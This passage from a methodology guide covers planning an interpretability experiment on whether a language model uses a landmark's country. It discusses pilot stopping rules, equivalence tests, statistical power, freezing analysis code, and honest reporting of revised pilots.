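| The controls work, and the upper end is 0.1 or higher | Go on |

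If the true effect is zero, she would end the project about half the time under this rule. If it is 0.1, she would end the project by mistake about 5% of the time. An observed average of 0.22 would give an interval from about 0.12 to 0.32, so she would continue. The rule is lenient because she would rather run an unnecessary experiment on 300 prompts than risk missing a real finding. If the main experiment took months, she should make the pilot larger or the rule stricter.

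The main experiment has enough templates for the equivalence test:

| Main result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The 95% interval is entirely above 0.1 | The model uses the country enough to matter |
| The 90% interval is entirely between −0.1 and 0.1 | Any use of the country is too small to matter |
| Anything else | Unresolved, although an interval above zero still shows some effect |

If the pilot's standard deviation is accurate and the true effect is zero, she has about a 93% chance of showing that it is negligible. If the true effect is 0.18, the interval has about an 80% chance of lying entirely above 0.1. An effect between 0 and 0.18 may well give an inconclusive result, and she could add templates if that would be a problem.

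The criteria should also cover details that seem too minor to write down. Noël found 12 ways to carry out one published probing method that all fit its description but differed in details such as which layers to include and which tokens to drop before averaging. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, far more than the models did. The researcher can avoid this problem by freezing the code along with the criteria.

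"Revise" also needs a limit, such as two revisions, each with a stated reason for the failure and a new set of pilot prompts. Steinhardt warns that a failed experiment usually rules out only one of many possible implementations of an idea, so the reason for the failure matters more than the failure. If the swap fails because Egyptian and Peruvian landmarks differ in age as well as country, she can choose landmarks of similar age, but if she can't find a reason, another variation will probably fail in the same way.

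Repeated pilots don't bias the main experiment, because the main experiment uses new prompts and a method fixed in advance. But she should report how many versions she tried. If the country swap works only in its third version, at one layer and for a selected list of landmarks, it supports a narrower claim than the one she started with.
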